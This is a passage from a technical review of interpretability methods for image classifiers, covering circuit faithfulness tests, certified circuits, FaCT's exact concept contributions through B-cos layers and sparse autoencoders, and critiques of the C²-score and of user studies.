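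Kwon and colleagues also surveyed 33 people. More than 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought GCC captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than VCC, another class-level method. However, GCC keeps only connections between units that respond to similar pictures, and such connections will look appropriate to most people.

The best evidence for individual circuits comes from an image of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 misclassified as a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit whose example pictures resembled soccer balls raised the schipperke logit, as did doubling the activations in a circuit related to schipperkes. The researchers used the circuits' apparent meanings to interpret the error, and both interventions changed the logit in the direction expected from those meanings.

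### Keeping only the circuit

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) tests faithfulness more directly in vision transformers. Software makes a copy of each picture with the object removed and the background filled in. Connections inside the circuit carry their values from the original picture, and all others carry their values from the altered copy. If the network still recognizes the object, the circuit's connections were enough for recognition. This method also avoids replacing activations with zeros, which is one of the problems with deletion tests. Testing connections has another advantage over removing whole units, because one unit may take part in several circuits.

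Their definition counts a circuit as faithful if its performance is at most slightly worse than the full model's. It sets no limit on how much better the circuit may be, and the results of Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, show why that matters. They found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, set all other channels to zero, and tested each circuit on pictures of its own class:

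| Pictures | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A, unusually difficult photographs | 7% | 60% | 94% |

Anani and colleagues consider the higher accuracy an improvement. But a circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on a test containing only crocodiles. If the full network gets 93% of the difficult photographs wrong while the circuit gets 94% right, the circuit can't explain the network's mistakes. Unlike a one-sided definition, the absolute difference in *Interpretability in the Wild* would reveal this mismatch.

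Certification is meant to make circuits less dependent on the example pictures. Anani and colleagues report that replacing a few pictures with equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially. They therefore repeat the search on 1,000 random subsets of the pictures and keep only the units found in more than 95% of the searches. With their standard settings, this guarantees that adding, removing or replacing one picture would not change the decision to include a unit. GCC usually starts from one picture, so its circuits may be especially sensitive to which picture is used. Running it on several similar photographs of a scoreboard would show how many of the 17 circuits reappear.

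Stability can also conflict with faithfulness. For digital watches, certification kept units that respond to watch faces and removed unstable ones that respond to hands and wrists, which Anani and colleagues call spurious cues. But if the network uses wrists to recognize watches, a faithful explanation has to include them.

### FaCT builds the explanation into the network

GCC explains an ordinary network but only approximates its computation. In *FaCT* (NeurIPS 2025), Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues change the network so that they can calculate each concept's contribution exactly.

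The ordinary layers are replaced by B-cos layers, which have no added constants. With a weight vector ŵ of length 1, a B-cos unit turns its input x into

(ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),

where B controls how strongly the unit favours inputs that point in the same direction as its weights. For any particular input, the cosine is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the input's entries. The same holds for a stack of such layers, although the weights differ from one input to the next.

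FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder into a trained B-cos network. The autoencoder also has no constants, and it allows between 8 and 64 active concepts at each position. The rest of the network receives only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so everything that affects the output from there on must pass through the concepts. Two sums then hold exactly:

class score = sum of the concepts' contributions,

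concept activation = sum of the pixels' contributions.

In one picture of a school bus, a "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the class score. With autoencoders in two layers, the same calculation can also link concepts to each other. For example, an early "curve" concept contributed 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept. GCC might have excluded that link, because the pictures that most activate "curve" need not be the ones that most activate "wheel".

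On ImageNet, inserting the autoencoder reduced accuracy by less than 3% in every network and layer tested. This drop is relative to a B-cos network, so it excludes any accuracy lost by switching from ordinary layers to B-cos layers. Processing 50,000 images took at most 112 seconds with the autoencoder, compared with 104 without it. Like a bottleneck model, FaCT can't explain an ordinary classifier that is already in use.

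### What an exact contribution measures

Suppose the unit for "school bus" has the weights (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2, and its two inputs are the concepts "wheel" and "yellow":

| Wheel, yellow | Class score | Wheel's contribution | Yellow's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 3, 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0 |
| 0, 4 | 2.56 | 0 | 2.56 |

In the first row, the contributions add up to 5. But if the yellow disappears, the score falls by 3.92, not 3.2, because the remaining input no longer matches the weights and the wheel's contribution also shrinks. A user therefore can't infer from an exact contribution what would happen without the concept.

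There are also other ways to divide the score. Averaging the effect of adding each concept over both possible orders, as ConceptSHAP does with completeness, gives 1.76 for the wheel and 3.24 for yellow, which again add up to 5. Since both divisions add up to the score, that alone doesn't make FaCT's the right one, but FaCT's follows the network's own calculation on the given picture, which is a good reason to prefer it.

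Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also tested their concept contributions by deletion. Removing concepts in order of contribution lowered the class score and accuracy faster than removing them in the order given by gradients or Sobol indices. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because, with so many concepts, the researchers had to use four rounds of sampling instead of CRAFT's 32. Even then, computing the indices took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

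### The C²-score

FaCT's exactness does not show whether a concept responds to the same kind of thing in different pictures. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measure this consistency with the C²-score. Human annotations of object parts would not work well here because they omit many of FaCT's concepts, such as a ship's mast or the white stripe on a dog's face.

The C²-score instead uses DINOv2, a separate vision model that describes every region of a picture by a vector. For each image I, the method averages these vectors over the pixels that activated the concept, giving more weight to pixels that contributed more. The result is a vector e_I. The concept's consistency is

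Σ s_I s_J cos(e_I, e_J), over all pairs of different images I and J,

where s_I is the share of the concept's total activation that comes from image I. If a "wheel" concept highlights wheels in every picture, the vectors should be similar and the consistency high. The C²-score subtracts the consistency of random regions, then averages over the concepts.

FaCT's concepts had an average consistency score of 0.37 in one comparison, while the individual units of the same kind of network scored 0.09. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also report higher consistency for FaCT than for CRAFT, but that comparison is problematic because the two methods have different random baselines. Random regions have a consistency of 0.0005 across all of ImageNet and 0.40 within a single class, where the pictures are already alike. Each CRAFT concept belongs to one class, so 0.40 is subtracted from its consistency,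 and even a perfectly consistent concept would score only about 0.6. FaCT's concepts are available to all classes, so only 0.0005 is subtracted from theirs.

However, some of FaCT's concepts respond mainly to one class. If such a concept highlighted random regions in pictures of that class, it would score about 0.40, which is higher than FaCT's average. Many of FaCT's concepts appear in several classes, so this effect can't explain all of its results. A fairer baseline would keep each concept's pictures and randomize only the highlighted regions.

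### Does an exact account mean that people understand it?

In FaCT's user study, 38 volunteers saw the ten pictures that most activated each concept in a set and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable the concept was. The study covered 200 of FaCT's concepts and 60 ordinary units, and participants found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable. Every participant's ratings correlated positively with the C²-score, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them.

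Some participants saw the pictures alone, while others also saw maps of the pixels that had activated the concept. The maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. The rating of one concept, which responded to upward-facing curves, rose by 2.5 points. But the comparison shown in the paper covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Each concept received only about four ratings in each condition, so some of those low scores will have been due to chance, and a second group would probably have given higher ratings even without the maps.

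The volunteers rated whether they could see a meaning in each concept, but nobody checked whether the meaning they saw was correct. Two people could give a concept 5 out of 5, one because it shows dogs and the other because it shows fur. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation need not be interpretable, and that some of FaCT's concepts received low ratings. FaCT can calculate exact contributions for the always-active concepts in its early layers, but those concepts may just represent average activations, so a person would learn little from them.

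The concepts also depend on the autoencoder. The researchers trained several autoencoders on the same layer, allowing different numbers of active concepts, and the resulting sets of concepts scored 0.70 or 0.76 for similarity. Each autoencoder would give an exact account of its own model, but the accounts would use partly different concepts.

FaCT includes an example in which a concept's contribution is exact but its name is misleading. The model had mistaken a basketball picture for volleyball. Because both classes use the same concepts, the researchers could see that some, such as a ball and jerseys, had contributed to both scores. CRAFT, which searches for concepts one class at a time, listed a floor concept twice without connecting the two. One of FaCT's shared concepts looked to the researchers like a person in a sports shirt, but the best of three names suggested by a CLIP-based method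 was "rugby". The name doesn't change the concept's contribution, but a user who read "rugby" would misunderstand why the model confused the two sports.

FaCT would make it easy to test whether people understand a concept. Researchers could show them the ten example pictures, ask them to predict which new pictures will activate the concept, and compare their answers with the model's activation values. Someone who mistook the sports-shirt concept for rugby would expect a high activation for a rugby ball lying on an empty field.
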